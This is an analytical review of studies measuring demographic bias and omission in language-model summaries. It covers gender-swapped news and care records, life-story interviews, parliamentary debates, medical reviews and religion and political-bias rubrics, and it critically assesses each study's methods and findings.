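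The summaries had almost no gender bias in whom they included. The highest inclusion score, 0.04, is what a model would get if it kept 51% of the people of one gender and 50% of the other.

Steen and Markert checked that their measure could detect a bias they had caused on purpose, because a measure that always gave low scores would produce the same result. When they added "Please put a particular focus on the women mentioned in the text" to Llama-2 13B's instructions, the inclusion score rose from 0.04 to 0.71, equivalent to keeping 63% of women and 50% of men. The word-list score rose from 0.07 to 0.42. The check shows that the method detects a large bias, and the confidence intervals give some idea of how large a bias it could still miss. For BART trained on XSum, the interval for the inclusion score reached 0.11, equivalent to keeping about 53% of one group and 50% of the other.

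They repeated the test with first names and surnames associated with black and white Americans. Six of the seven models scored between 0.01 and 0.04. BART trained on XSum scored 0.17 and included the black-associated names more often.

The low inclusion scores are only limited evidence against bias, for two reasons. News articles tend to put the most important information first, so a summariser that mostly follows the opening does little selection. Steen and Markert warn that bias could appear where selection is harder, such as in summaries of several documents. The score also counts the people mentioned in a summary but not the facts given about them. Mrs Hale appears in every summary of her own record, including the one that leaves out her falls, so a model that dropped falls only from women's records could still score zero. Detecting that requires counting themes, as Rickman did for care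 records.

### Invented men and "first women"

The people the models invented were overwhelmingly men. For example, BART trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles invented 238 men and 29 women, not counting names whose gender the software could not determine.

The size of the skew doesn't measure how often a model invents people. Llama-2 70B has a higher hallucination score than BART trained on XSum (0.41 against 0.37), but only about 1% of the people it named were invented, compared with about half of those BART named. BART's summaries therefore contained far more invented men.

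Many of the names belong to real people who were prominent when the original articles appeared, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Richard Nixon. Models sometimes restored a person's original name despite the alteration, or added a first name where the article gave only a surname. Steen and Markert found that this explained most of Llama-2's cases. Some of the skew could be a side effect of the method, since they had left the surnames unchanged, so they tested this by changing the surnames too. Llama-2 13B's score fell from 0.44 to 0.32, but the other models' scores changed much less and some went up.

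BART and Pegasus also credited articles to journalists who had not written them. BART trained on XSum named the writer Farai Sevenzo 352 times, apparently because its training data included a series of columns with a standard introduction. This error is more serious than restoring an old name because it credits a real, usually male writer with someone else's work.

Distinguishability was highest for BART trained on XSum. To check whether a difference in quality explained this, Steen and Markert had GPT-3.5 rate the relevance of the summaries on a five-point scale. The averages for men and women differed by only 0.07. They then read the summaries that differed most and found a pattern in stories about appointments to powerful positions. The model had written "first woman" 12 times and "first female" 11 times, but "first man" once and "first male" never. In one case it called Melissa Levin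 the first female executive of her company, which was not in the article.

The phrase presents a woman in a powerful job as an exception, though it may sound like praise. It appeared only 23 times in thousands of summaries, and none of the other models showed the same pattern, so it is weak evidence about language models in general. It does illustrate a limit of the inclusion score, which would record only that the summary mentioned Levin.

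### Later tests on newer models

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, ran the same benchmark on eight models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3. They used one male and one female version of each of the 683 articles and asked for one-sentence summaries. Inclusion scores ranged from 0.007 for a small Llama model to 0.088 for o4-mini. A score of 0.088 is equivalent to keeping 52% of one gender and 50% of the other. Mekky and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Chance variation tends to push the inclusion score up because it can't fall below zero. With a tenth as many inputs as in the original study, it is hard to tell whether 0.088 reflects any bias.

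The models' hallucination scores ranged from 0.259 to 0.500, with Claude Sonnet 4 the highest. A score of 0.5 means that all the invented people whose gender the software could identify were of one gender, so a model that invented two men would get the same score as one that invented two hundred. The score therefore doesn't measure factual reliability, although Mekky and colleagues take Claude's score as a sign that it is less reliable. Each model probably invented few people of identifiable gender. Llama-2 70B invented 285 in 13,660 longer summaries, and at that rate a model would invent fewer than 30 in the 1,366 summaries that each one wrote here.

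Mekky and colleagues classify bias in news summarisation as only mildly harmful, partly because readers can usually open the original article. That is reasonable for news, but less so for a case file that an official reads only in summary.

Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, tested whether summaries leave out facts that matter to a decision, without first listing those facts. They used 70 short texts, each giving arguments for and against a request, such as for a loan, a visa or parole. They varied the applicant's age, gender and ethnic or national background, in English and Dutch, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o summarise every version. A script then masked the words that revealed the applicant's group, and a model decided from the masked summary whether to grant the request. If the summaries had tended to drop the arguments in favour of older applicants, those applicants would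 have had fewer requests granted, even though the deciding model wasn't given their age.

The applicant's group made almost no difference to the summaries. The only significant effect was for age in GPT-3.5's English summaries, and Huijzer and Chen think it could be a chance result of running so many tests. The length and sentiment of the summaries hardly varied either. But when the same models read the full requests and decided directly, they tended to favour women, younger people and African Americans, especially when the text stated the person's group. Bias in a model's decisions is evidently a poor predictor of bias in its summaries. However, the texts averaged only 120 words, which leaves little to omit, so the result may not hold for long records.

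### Religious identity in news summaries

*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) applies matched pairs to religion. The benchmark has 1,200 base prompts of six types, each in five versions that describe a person as Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular. In one type, the model must summarise a news item in exactly two sentences as a neutral wire-service journalist. The items are neutral or positive. In the paper's example, a Muslim community organiser in Detroit announces a new literacy centre for young people, paid for by private donations. Only the word for the person's religion changes between versions.

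Mohammad and Sheikh designed this task to reveal shifts in tone, hedging and emphasis, but they measure only whether the summary associates the person with violence, threat or crime. A classifier labels the summaries, and people review a tenth of its labels. A summary that hinted at something suspicious about the donations might pass this test. The test would also miss a pattern in which the model mentioned the organiser's religion when it was Islam and left it out when it was Christianity, though that would be easy to count.

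The study has no findings yet. Mohammad and Sheikh state that the numbers in their draft are placeholders, including the only figures for the news task. The abstract presents large anti-Muslim effects as results, but they can't count as evidence until the experiments are done.

The example item in the news task is a single sentence, so a model that has to write two sentences about it doesn't need to leave anything out and may have to add something. The task could reveal invented associations, but it would test selection poorly unless the items were longer.

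Another MIRAGE task is better suited to that purpose. The model summarizes an asylum claim in at most 100 words for an official who will assess the applicant's credibility. The files are identical except for a name associated with a particular religion. Some facts help the applicant, such as supporting documents and a claim filed on time, and others may hurt, such as the absence of physical violence. Mohammad and Sheikh plan to compare decision scores, which don't fit the task well because the model writes a summary and makes no decision. Counting how often each fact appears in the summaries for each group would be more informative.

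## Measuring omission without a matched text

Researchers cannot turn every text into a matched pair. Changing the pronouns in a Black woman's account of her own life does not make it a white man's account, and replacing the children in a drug trial with adults would make it a different trial. To study omission in summaries of such texts, researchers need another way to decide what the summaries should have included.

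### What a charge of omission requires

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, argue that a charge of omission always compares a text with a better one that could have stood in its place, even if the critic never writes the better one down. They call the harm "erasure" and list six things that a critic has to specify. For the calm summary of Mrs Hale's record, these might be:

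- **The target**, which is whoever or whatever the text plays down. Here it is her falls.
- **The object of analysis**, which is the text under examination. Here it is the calm summary.
- **The base knowledge**, which is the information the text ought to reflect. Here it is her care record.
- **The background conditions**, which are social or historical patterns that ought not to continue. One might be a habit in care services of taking women's needs less seriously than men's.
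- **The alternative**, which reflects the same information and does less to continue the pattern. Here it is the neutral summary.
- **The de-emphasis**, which is the difference between the two texts. Here the falls are missing and the radio has taken their place.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a news summariser writes that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". A reader might find this evasive without being able to say why. Writing out an alternative, such as "police officers shot and killed him", shows that the summary obscures who fired. The critic still has to explain why that matters, and Liu and colleagues cite research on news coverage that plays down police use of deadly force. If the article never said who fired, the critic could not fault the summariser for leaving it out.

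This definition is narrower than selective framing in one respect. A model that omitted falls only from men's records would be framing men selectively, but this would count as erasure only if the critic could name a harmful pattern that the omission continued. The definition is also broader in one respect, because Liu and colleagues think a single output can sometimes establish erasure.

Liu and colleagues also reviewed nine earlier papers on erasure and found that few stated the alternative they measured erasure against. One measured "geographic erasure" by comparing the probability that a model completes "I am from" with a given country's name to that country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues ask why these two figures should match, since one could equally compare the probability to the country's share of the model's users. For another paper, they had to infer from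 the calculations that the researchers probably wanted descriptions of poorer and richer countries to contain equal amounts about culture.

Researchers usually take the alternative from the source text or from a rubric, which is a list of what a fair answer would cover.

### Life stories and their summaries

*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries with their sources for 154 interviews in which American adults told their life stories. Each person imagined their life as a novel and described its chapters, speaking about 3,000 words on average. In the full group of participants, 57% were white and 43% Black, and 64% were women. Psychologists look for common themes in such collections. If they use a language model to read the interviews, its selection patterns could carry over into their findings.

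The interviews are confidential, so Subbiah and colleagues used three small open models that they could run on their own secure machines: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. All three date from 2024 and are far behind current systems. Each model wrote five summaries of every interview, each explaining in five to seven sentences how the person finds meaning in life, and then listed the person's core values. The researchers repeated the whole run with a sentence added to the prompt stating the interviewee's race and gender.

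One of the three measurements was how closely the summaries matched the interviews in wording and in meaning. It used *precision*, which is roughly the share of a summary that has a match in the source. Precision is good for detecting invented content but almost useless for finding omissions, because a summary that left out a murder but reported everything else accurately could still get a perfect score. The opposite measure, *recall*, is the share of the source that has a match in the summary.

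The next measure covered psychological states. Word lists count how often a text mentions subjects such as family, work or leisure, and rate how pleasant or powerful its words are. A related method rates how warm and how competent a person sounds. For each of these, Subbiah and colleagues calculated how far the summaries had moved from the interview:

$$\text{change} = \frac{2(m - d)}{|m| + |d|}$$

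Here $d$ is the value for the interview and $m$ is the average for its summaries. If words about family make up 2% of an interview and 3% of its summaries, the change is 2 × 1 / 5 = 0.4. If the summaries contain no such words, the change is −2. The calculation compares each person's summaries with their own interview, so a group that talks more about family does not automatically produce a gap. It can detect the omission of a subject but not of a particular fact.

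The last measure covered the values that the model listed, such as "hard work". For each value, the researchers calculated the share of people for whom the model listed it at least once. They then subtracted the share when the prompt didn't state race and gender from the share when it did. This comes close to a matched pair, because the interview is the same both times. But it compares a woman whom the prompt calls Black with the same woman when the prompt doesn't mention race, not with a white woman who told the same story. The model may also have guessed her race from the interview, in which case stating it in the prompt would change little.

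The summaries' overlap in wording with the interviews was similar for all groups, but their closeness in meaning differed. Qwen's summaries were furthest in meaning from the interviews of Black men. Llama-3B's were closer for white men than for Black men or Black women, and Llama-8B's were closer for white men than for white women. The table gives the main results for the other two measures. Each change in its middle column is relative to at least one other group.

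| Group | Summaries compared with interviews | Listed values when the prompt stated race and gender |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | Warmer in all three models, more powerful in both Llama models, often the smallest increase in words about family | Fewer mentions of self-awareness or growth in all three models |
| Black women | More about work, warmer in Llama-3B | Fewer mentions of perseverance in Llama-3B |
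| White men | More positive, largest increases in competence | More mentions of hard work in Llama-8B |
| White women | More about leisure | Fewer mentions of hard work in Llama-8B |

Subbiah and colleagues describe many of these shifts as small and accept that some of the models may still be good enough for research. They tested twenty values across four groups and three models, for a total of 240 comparisons, and at their threshold about 12 would look significant in any one direction by chance. The results for hard work and perseverance each come from one model and could easily be due to chance. The drop in self-awareness or growth for Black men is harder to dismiss as chance because it appeared in all three models.

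To check the measures against human judgement, three psychology students who already worked with these interviews rated the summaries of eight of them, two from each group. The students read those eight interviews in full. They found racial stereotypes in 21% of the summaries that Llama-8B and Qwen wrote about Black interviewees, in 8% of Llama-3B's, and in none about white interviewees. They found gender stereotypes in 25% to 33% of the summaries about men, depending on the model, and in 8% to 12% of those about women. But these figures come from only four men and four women, so one unusual interview could change them substantially. Pairs of students also gave the same rating only 58% of the time.

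The students' written comments give the most direct evidence of omission. The summaries of one interview consistently left out the death of the person's brother. A woman spoke at length about being sexually abused as a child, and the summaries did not mention it. Subbiah and colleagues suspect that safety training, which steers models away from some sexual content, may be the reason. The summaries of another interview mentioned a father's murder, but as a flat statement of fact. One man described doing well at school before family troubles contributed to his addiction, but a summary left out the school years and stated that his whole life had revolved around addiction.

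The researchers asked the students directly about significant omissions but discarded the answers because the students had thought the summaries covered the whole interview, when the models had seen only the part about life chapters. They also removed written comments affected by the same misunderstanding. The remaining comments are good evidence that small models can leave out the most serious events in a person's life, but they do not show that this happens to one group more than another.

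The prompt asked how each person finds meaning in life, so a seven-sentence answer could reasonably leave out a brother's death. It is harder to defend leaving out abuse that a woman chose to discuss at length when asked for the main chapters of her life.

### Whose speeches survive

A debate has many speakers, so a researcher can measure how much of each speaker's contribution appears in the summary. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* does this for 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, summarised the debates.

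The researchers first use an invented debate to show why an ordinary similarity score is a poor measure of omission. John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste, and Ringo would rather have pastries. Compared with the whole debate, a faithful summary scores 0.79, one that leaves Ringo out scores 0.71, and a legitimate paraphrase scores only 0.62. The score therefore penalizes rewording more than leaving out one of the three speakers.

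Their own method works speaker by speaker:

1. Give a second model the summary, without the debate, and the name of one speaker.
2. Have it reconstruct the issues, positions, arguments and proposals that the summary attributes to that speaker.
3. Compare the reconstruction with the original speech.
4. Repeat for every speaker.

Leaving Ringo out now lowers the score far more, from 0.77 for the faithful summary to 0.51. The paraphrase scores 0.56, so the method still penalises a summary heavily for paraphrasing. The score also splits into recall, which the researchers use to measure inclusion bias, and precision, which they use to measure hallucination bias. Three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% accurate.

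The largest effect came from when a person spoke. The scores below are calculated from the study's coefficients for a curve fitted to each model's results. They cover debates that the model summarised in one step.

| Model | First speaker | Middle of the debate | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
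| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Sonnet 4's score for the middle of a debate is well under half its score for the opening speaker. Phi-4 and Gemma 3, the two small open models, left out many of the middle speakers. This effect of speaking order can produce a difference between social groups. If a parliament always called its smaller parties in the middle of a debate, even a model with no political preference would leave them out more often than larger ones.

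The researchers therefore adjusted for speaking order before comparing parties. Members of left-of-centre parties were still represented better, most clearly in the Claude models' summaries. The difference was mainly in recall, meaning that the summaries included more of what these members said. For Phi-4, the gap became measurable only when it summarised the debates in stages, because its one-step summaries left out so many speakers from every party.

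This is evidence of unequal coverage, but weaker evidence of political bias in the models. The analysis adjusts for when a member spoke, but not for the length or content of the speech. A summary has room for only a small part of a long speech, and concrete proposals may be easier to condense than general criticism. If left-of-centre members tended to speak briefly or propose more, their speeches would have higher recall even if the model were impartial. The sources may be skewed, as they were in the news studies. A researcher could test this by swapping the party labels on unchanged speeches.

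Speakers of languages with less written material online also scored lower, even when the models were given the Parliament's official English translations. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that some meaning had already been lost because the Parliament often translates through an intermediate language. The scoring software may also be a cause, since it compares each reconstruction with the speech in its original language, and the researchers acknowledge that such software has limits with less common languages.

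### Which ages survive

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not See Age*, looked specifically for words that say how old the patients were. These words matter because doctors rely on systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, and a treatment that is safe for adults may harm a child. The researchers collected 44 reviews, 15 about children, 14 about adults and 15 about older adults. They gave three models the abstracts of the studies behind each review and asked them to write the review's abstract.

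They scored the results with a measure they call the Demographic Salience Score. With the weights they chose, it comes down to:

$$\text{DSS} = R - H - L$$

$R$ is the share of age terms in the published review's abstract that the model's version retains. $H$ is the share of age terms in the model's version that have no match in the published abstract. $L$ is a penalty for exceeding a length limit. A version that retains eight of ten age terms, has one unmatched term among its own ten and stays within the limit scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Negative totals count as zero.

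The table shows the retained share, $R$, when the prompt did not mention age, followed by the full score in brackets.

| Model | Children | Adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 84% (0.72) | 81% (0.69) | 92% (0.78) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97% (0) | 78% (0) | 98% (0.79) |
| Longformer | 91% (0.63) | 45% (0.27) | 95% (0.78) |

All three models retained the fewest age terms for adults. Qwen retained most of the terms it should have, so its two zeros come from unmatched terms and excessive length. A single score can hide the omission rate it was partly meant to measure, so the share of terms retained is more useful.

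The age gap is hard to interpret because Aghaebe and colleagues tested whether the models differed from one another within an age group, but not whether the age groups differed. Each group had about 15 reviews, on different medical subjects, so chance could account for a gap of a few points. Longformer's drop to 45% is much larger. One possible reason is that medicine treats adults as the default patient, so the studies may make a model less likely to mention adults' age.

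The scoring also compares the model's version with the published abstract, which the model never saw, rather than with the studies it worked from. A term could therefore count as omitted even if none of the study abstracts contained it. In one case, the researchers counted a model's mention of prisoners in a review of ways to help young adults stop smoking as a hallucination, because the published review had not mentioned them. Prisoners may well have taken part in one of the studies. Some of the reported values of $H$ also cannot be correct, because $H$ is a share and cannot exceed 1. Qwen's figure for children was 2.06 when the prompt named the age group.

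### Rubrics for missing perspectives

When someone asks a chatbot how to save a marriage, there is no source text to compare with the answer. A researcher who thinks the answer leaves something out has to say in advance what it should contain.

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models leave religion out of their answers. Its benchmark has 150 questions on subjects such as grief, forgiveness, addiction and honesty, none of which mentions religion. An answer gets full credit if it refers to any religious idea, practice or leader, even in passing. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, grades the answers. Across 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average score was 0.084, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion.

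Wingate and colleagues compared the models' answers with the expectations of 1,125 Americans they surveyed. Each respondent read ten questions from a pool of 343 and rated whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The typical rating was about 3, or "maybe". Wingate and colleagues then kept the 150 questions where the models fell furthest short of these expectations.

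That last step accounts for much of the gap, since models will look bad on any questions chosen because models did badly on them. One in twelve is therefore not an estimate of how often models mention religion in ordinary advice. The survey also asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, and some respondents may want something different from software. Their expectations are also not the same as a standard of fairness. On one published example, "How old is the universe?", the models gave the scientific figure and got no credit. Wingate and colleagues suggest that an answer could have mentioned creation narratives, but many readers, including religious ones, would think the scientific answer complete.

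The paper also gives conflicting accounts of where models omit religion. According to its abstract, models mention religion more often in answering abstract questions about death or meaning than in giving practical advice about grief or marriage. The results section reports higher scores for grief and lower ones for meaning and purpose. Neither pattern is safe to cite until the researchers explain the discrepancy.

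The results do support a more modest finding, that many Americans think religion might belong in answers to these questions and current models seldom bring it up. This shows that models omit a perspective, but not that they treat groups differently. The rubric treats all religions alike, so a model that always suggested a pastor and never an imam would get a perfect score. Counting which religions each answer mentions would make the benchmark a test of selective framing.

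### Scoring coverage apart from tone

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a rubric that separates selection from wording. The company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, such as immigration and parenting. Each topic has five versions, which run from an angry liberal question through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. A grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer on five kinds of bias:

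- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant with charged language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one legitimate perspective and neglecting others, which OpenAI calls *asymmetric coverage*
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The distinction between charged language and asymmetric coverage is close to the one between sentiment bias and selective framing, although the groups here are political. A calm answer on border policy that gives only the economic case for immigration would avoid charged language but still have asymmetric coverage. OpenAI found that the three most common faults were personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and charged language. Angry liberal prompts drew more bias from the models than angry conservative ones.

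On a scale from 0 to 1, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. These scores combine five kinds of bias, so they don't show how much coverage improved, though OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models did better on all five. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias, but most real conversations aren't about politics, so this estimate is a poor guide to bias in political answers.

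A separate score for coverage would be most useful if OpenAI published it for each new model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) does not include one. Its bias section reports one test, in which a user gives a typically male or female name and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". A grader looks for harmful stereotypes in the differences between the answers. The test uses matched pairs, but a difference in what the answers leave out would count only if the grader saw a stereotype in it.

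### Who writes the rubric, and who grades

A rubric reflects its writers' view of what a good answer includes. The religious benchmark comes from a consortium of four religiously affiliated universities. The team used language models to select questions from real chat logs, instructing them to keep only those where a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. It then added 138 questions from religious sources, 60 of them from Latter-day Saint materials. Someone who thinks secular advice is complete would reject the benchmark's premise regardless of the results.

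OpenAI tested its own products using a definition of bias, prompts and reference answers that it wrote itself. It deserves some credit for the reference answers, which state the alternative openly, as few of the papers reviewed by Liu and colleagues did. Even these answers did not score a perfect zero under the rubric. But the grader must judge which viewpoints are "legitimate", and GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the models under test. If it omitted a perspective because its training had given that perspective little weight, it might also miss the omission when grading.

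Graders also disagree. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a test in which a grader compares a model's answers to requests from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the usual grader, but to check the test, Anthropic had GPT-5 also grade 250 prompts. The results differed most for Llama 4. Inspection showed that GPT-5 had sometimes passed pairs in which both sides received helpful answers but one answer had deeper arguments and better evidence. It had also passed some pairs in which one answer only noted that the issue was complex. Claude marked such pairs as uneven.

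Those disagreements concern what an answer contains, so they matter for measuring omission. One grader could rate a model even-handed and the other could rate it biased based on the same answers. The comparison does not show which grader was right, since that would require human ratings of the same pairs. Some of the disagreement may also be technical, because Claude's grades came from the probabilities it assigned to each verdict and GPT-5's came from its written verdict, so Anthropic could not set the same pass mark for both.

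Wingate and colleagues leave testing their grader's reliability to future work, but one of their published examples suggests that it needs checking. In the example, a user says they have made many mistakes in the past year and asks what to do. GPT-5.4's answer ends by suggesting a therapist, counsellor, "spiritual advisor" or trusted mentor. The rubric gives credit for any mention of a religious leader, yet the answer scored zero. The score is defensible because a spiritual adviser need not be religious, but another grader could easily have given credit.

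Narrow questions require less judgement from a grader. In the parliamentary study, the second model only had to find what a summary attributed to a named person, and the experts accepted nearly all of its work. "Does the summary mention that she lay on the floor for nine hours?" is similarly narrow, but graders asked "Is the summary balanced?" can each apply their own standard. With a list of specific facts, most of the disagreement is about which facts to include, and people can debate that before anyone runs the test.

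## A test on care records: one bias, two readings

Rickman measured tone and the selection of facts in the same summaries, and the two results appear to favour different groups. Summaries by Google's model Gemma were more positive about women than about men with identical care records, but they mentioned women's health problems less often. Where a service allocates care by need, a more positive summary can lead to someone getting less help.

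### How Rickman built the test

Rickman began with records written between 2010 and 2020 on 3,046 older people receiving care from a London local authority. As part of an assessment, social workers write a "pen portrait" of the person's needs. Rickman kept only portraits of 200 to 500 words. Longer ones overloaded the consumer graphics card that ran the models, and confidentiality rules prevented the use of larger machines in the cloud.

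Llama 3, a model from Meta, corrected the spelling and punctuation of each portrait and then produced a copy with the gender swapped. An 87-year-old "white British woman with reduced mobility" became a white British man with reduced mobility, in the same one-bedroom flat. Rickman discarded any pair whose versions differed in the number of sentences or in the number of words per sentence, not counting words such as "man" and "woman". Of the 617 remaining pairs, 361 came from portraits that social workers had written about women and 256 from portraits about men. The people described were 82.5 years old on average.

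Four models then summarised both versions of every portrait. Gemma and Llama 3 came out in 2024, and Rickman added two models from 2019, Google's T5 and Meta's BART, for comparison. Each model wrote summaries at six length settings, from a maximum of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) to no limit. That makes 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 7,404 per model.

Rickman compared the men's and women's summaries at three levels of detail. The comparison used sentiment scores to measure overall tone, word lists to count references to physical health, mental health and physical appearance and uses of subjective language, and a separate test for each dictionary word to find differences in wording.

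### The sentiment scores

Rickman first checked three scorers for bias on the input texts and rejected one based on DistilBERT, a small language model. Rickman reports in the study's appendices that it scored the male versions 0.0071 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rickman kept the other two, Regard and SiEBERT, because their scores differed by less than 0.001 between the male and female versions. SiEBERT labels each sentence as positive or negative and was trained mainly on reviews and social media posts.

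The table gives the average score of the women's summaries minus that of the men's. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

| Model | Regard | SiEBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +0.0069* | +0.042* |
| Llama 3 | −0.0021 | −0.0055 |
| BART | −0.0036 | +0.0094* |
| T5 | −0.0049* | −0.010* |

SiEBERT classified about four more sentences in every hundred as positive when Gemma's summary was about a woman. The gap on Regard is less than a tenth of the ordinary variation between one model's summaries of the same portrait, and almost the same size as the error that disqualified the DistilBERT scorer.

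Gemma's gaps are small but consistent. Rickman tested whether a few unusual records were responsible by drawing 1,000 random resamples of the 617 records and repeating the analysis on each. Gemma's gap was significant in all 1,000 on SiEBERT and in 962 on Regard. For Llama 3, the figures were 40 and 32, about as many as chance would produce. Llama 3's estimates are also precise enough to rule out gaps as large as Gemma's. BART and T5 fell in between, and some of the alternative statistical models found no significant gap for either.

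Both scorers rated Gemma as more positive about women, but they agreed on little else. Across all the summaries, the correlation between their scores was only 0.09, which is almost none. When the models could write longer summaries, Regard rated the summaries as more positive and SiEBERT rated them as more negative. For BART, the scorers even disagreed about which gender the summaries described more positively.

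Rickman therefore treats the scores as a sign that some difference exists, and uses the themes and words to find out what it is. A scorer trained on care records might do better, but nobody had built one. Its developers would have to decide how positive or negative each illness and care need is.

### What Gemma wrote about men and women

To make the theme lists, Rickman had Llama 3 and Gemma pick out candidate phrases from the portraits, then removed irrelevant ones by hand. The table shows how often words from each list appeared in the two newer models' summaries.

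| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used 4.7% more physical health words for men, 8.1% more mental health words and 9.9% more words about appearance. All three gaps were significant, and none of Llama 3's were. Gemma's physical health gap comes to about one extra word in every five or six men's summaries. An average like that could reflect a slight difference everywhere or a large one in a few cases. Rickman's examples show that large ones do occur:

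| Gemma on the man | Gemma on the woman |
|---|---|
| "unable to meet his needs at home" | "requires assistance with daily living activities" |
| "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care" |
| in hospital after a fall, treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | in hospital after a fall and "subsequent health complications" |

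In the top row, both summaries mention dementia and differ mainly in wording, which makes this a case of linguistic bias. In the bottom row, the woman's summary replaces her three illnesses with a general phrase. Rickman picked these pairs to illustrate the differences, so they don't show how common such differences are.

The word-by-word tests give a better idea of that. Rickman counted a word as different only if it passed two statistical tests, one on its total count and one that also took account of the portrait and the length limit. Gemma had 34 such words, BART 21, T5 two and Llama 3 none. These are some of Gemma's:

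| Word | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| describe | 3,295 | 1,764 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| able | 689 | 848 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

"Text" and "describe" top the list because Gemma often began a woman's summary by referring to the document, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs," while it more often began a man's by referring to the man. This difference may explain part of the gap in health words, because an opening about the document takes up much of a 50-token summary without naming a condition. If so, the gap should shrink as the length limit rises, but Rickman does not break down the theme counts by length.

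Other counts fit the examples less well. Gemma used "unable" more often for men, as the examples suggest, but it also used "require" and "able" more often for men, even though the examples show it using both words for women. The evidence that Gemma was blunter about men is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular euphemism about women.

Rickman's text also differs from the tables in two places. Rickman lists "status" among the words Gemma used more for men, but the table gives 134 uses for women and 64 for men. Rickman also says Gemma used more subjective language for men, but the totals differ by only ten words out of 44,000. Including "needs" in the list of subjective words may obscure a difference, because Gemma used it 447 more times for women. Without it, the totals would be roughly 18,500 for women and 18,900 for men.

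The physical health list has a similar quirk. It includes "care needs", so the sentence "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs" counts as a mention of physical health. The gap in specific conditions may be wider than 4.7%.

### Omission or invention

If a man's summary mentions delirium and the matching woman's doesn't, Gemma may have omitted it from the woman's summary or added it to the man's without any basis in the record. To find out which, Rickman searched every summary for 54 medical terms and checked whether each term found was also in the source record. Out of 1,599,264 combinations of term and summary, only 18 were hallucinations, where the term was missing from the record. Eleven were about women and seven about men.

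The denominator makes this look more impressive than it is, since most of the 54 terms would never come up in most summaries. Even so, 18 invented diagnoses across four models can't account for a gap of 674 physical health words in Gemma's summaries alone, so omission is a much better explanation.

The check covers only diagnoses. It would miss an invented claim that a woman is independent and can manage her own personal care, which might matter more to a care manager than a wrong diagnosis. It also doesn't show whether Gemma wrote too little about women's health or too much about men's. Rickman concludes that Gemma underemphasised women's needs, but the comparison is only between the two genders. Gemma's summaries of women contained more physical health words than Llama 3's summaries of either gender, though they may also have been longer.

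### Which group comes off worse

On sentiment alone, Gemma seems to treat men worse. A council that monitored only sentiment scores would conclude that its software was biased against men. It might then try to make men's summaries more positive, which it could easily do by mentioning fewer of their problems.

But a care summary is meant to report those problems. In *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), a press release from the London School of Economics, where Rickman works, Rickman explains that perceived need determines access to care. Rickman expects summaries to be most useful to people who don't yet know the case, such as managers deciding how to allocate it. A manager who reads that a man has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility has good reason to send someone soon, but would find reasons to wait in the summary of the woman with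 the same record. A visit should correct some of the false impression, though the woman may wait longer for it, and Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect a visit to correct everything.

The sentiment scores have some value too, because blunt wording can harm the person it describes. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) cites research suggesting that stigmatising language in clinical notes may reinforce staff's biases, encourage decisions based on preconceptions and damage patients' trust. Gemma called one man "a disabled individual" and the matching woman "a wheelchair user". When carers arrived late, the woman's summary included a note that the agency usually dealt with such problems promptly, while the man's described disruptions to his routine as potentially "problematic", which makes him sound difficult. Gemma also used more words about men's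 appearance than women's, from a list that includes "bath", "dress", "dirty" and "unkempt". A manager might take "unable to meet his needs at home" as grounds for moving a man into residential care against his wishes.

The same pair of summaries could cause both harms, with the man getting more hours of care and a less respectful description. The content seems the better guide for deciding how much care someone needs, since leaving out an infection removes a reason to help and the word "unable" usually adds one. The sentiment scores may better reflect whether a description respects the person's dignity, though neither scorer was designed to detect stigma in care notes.

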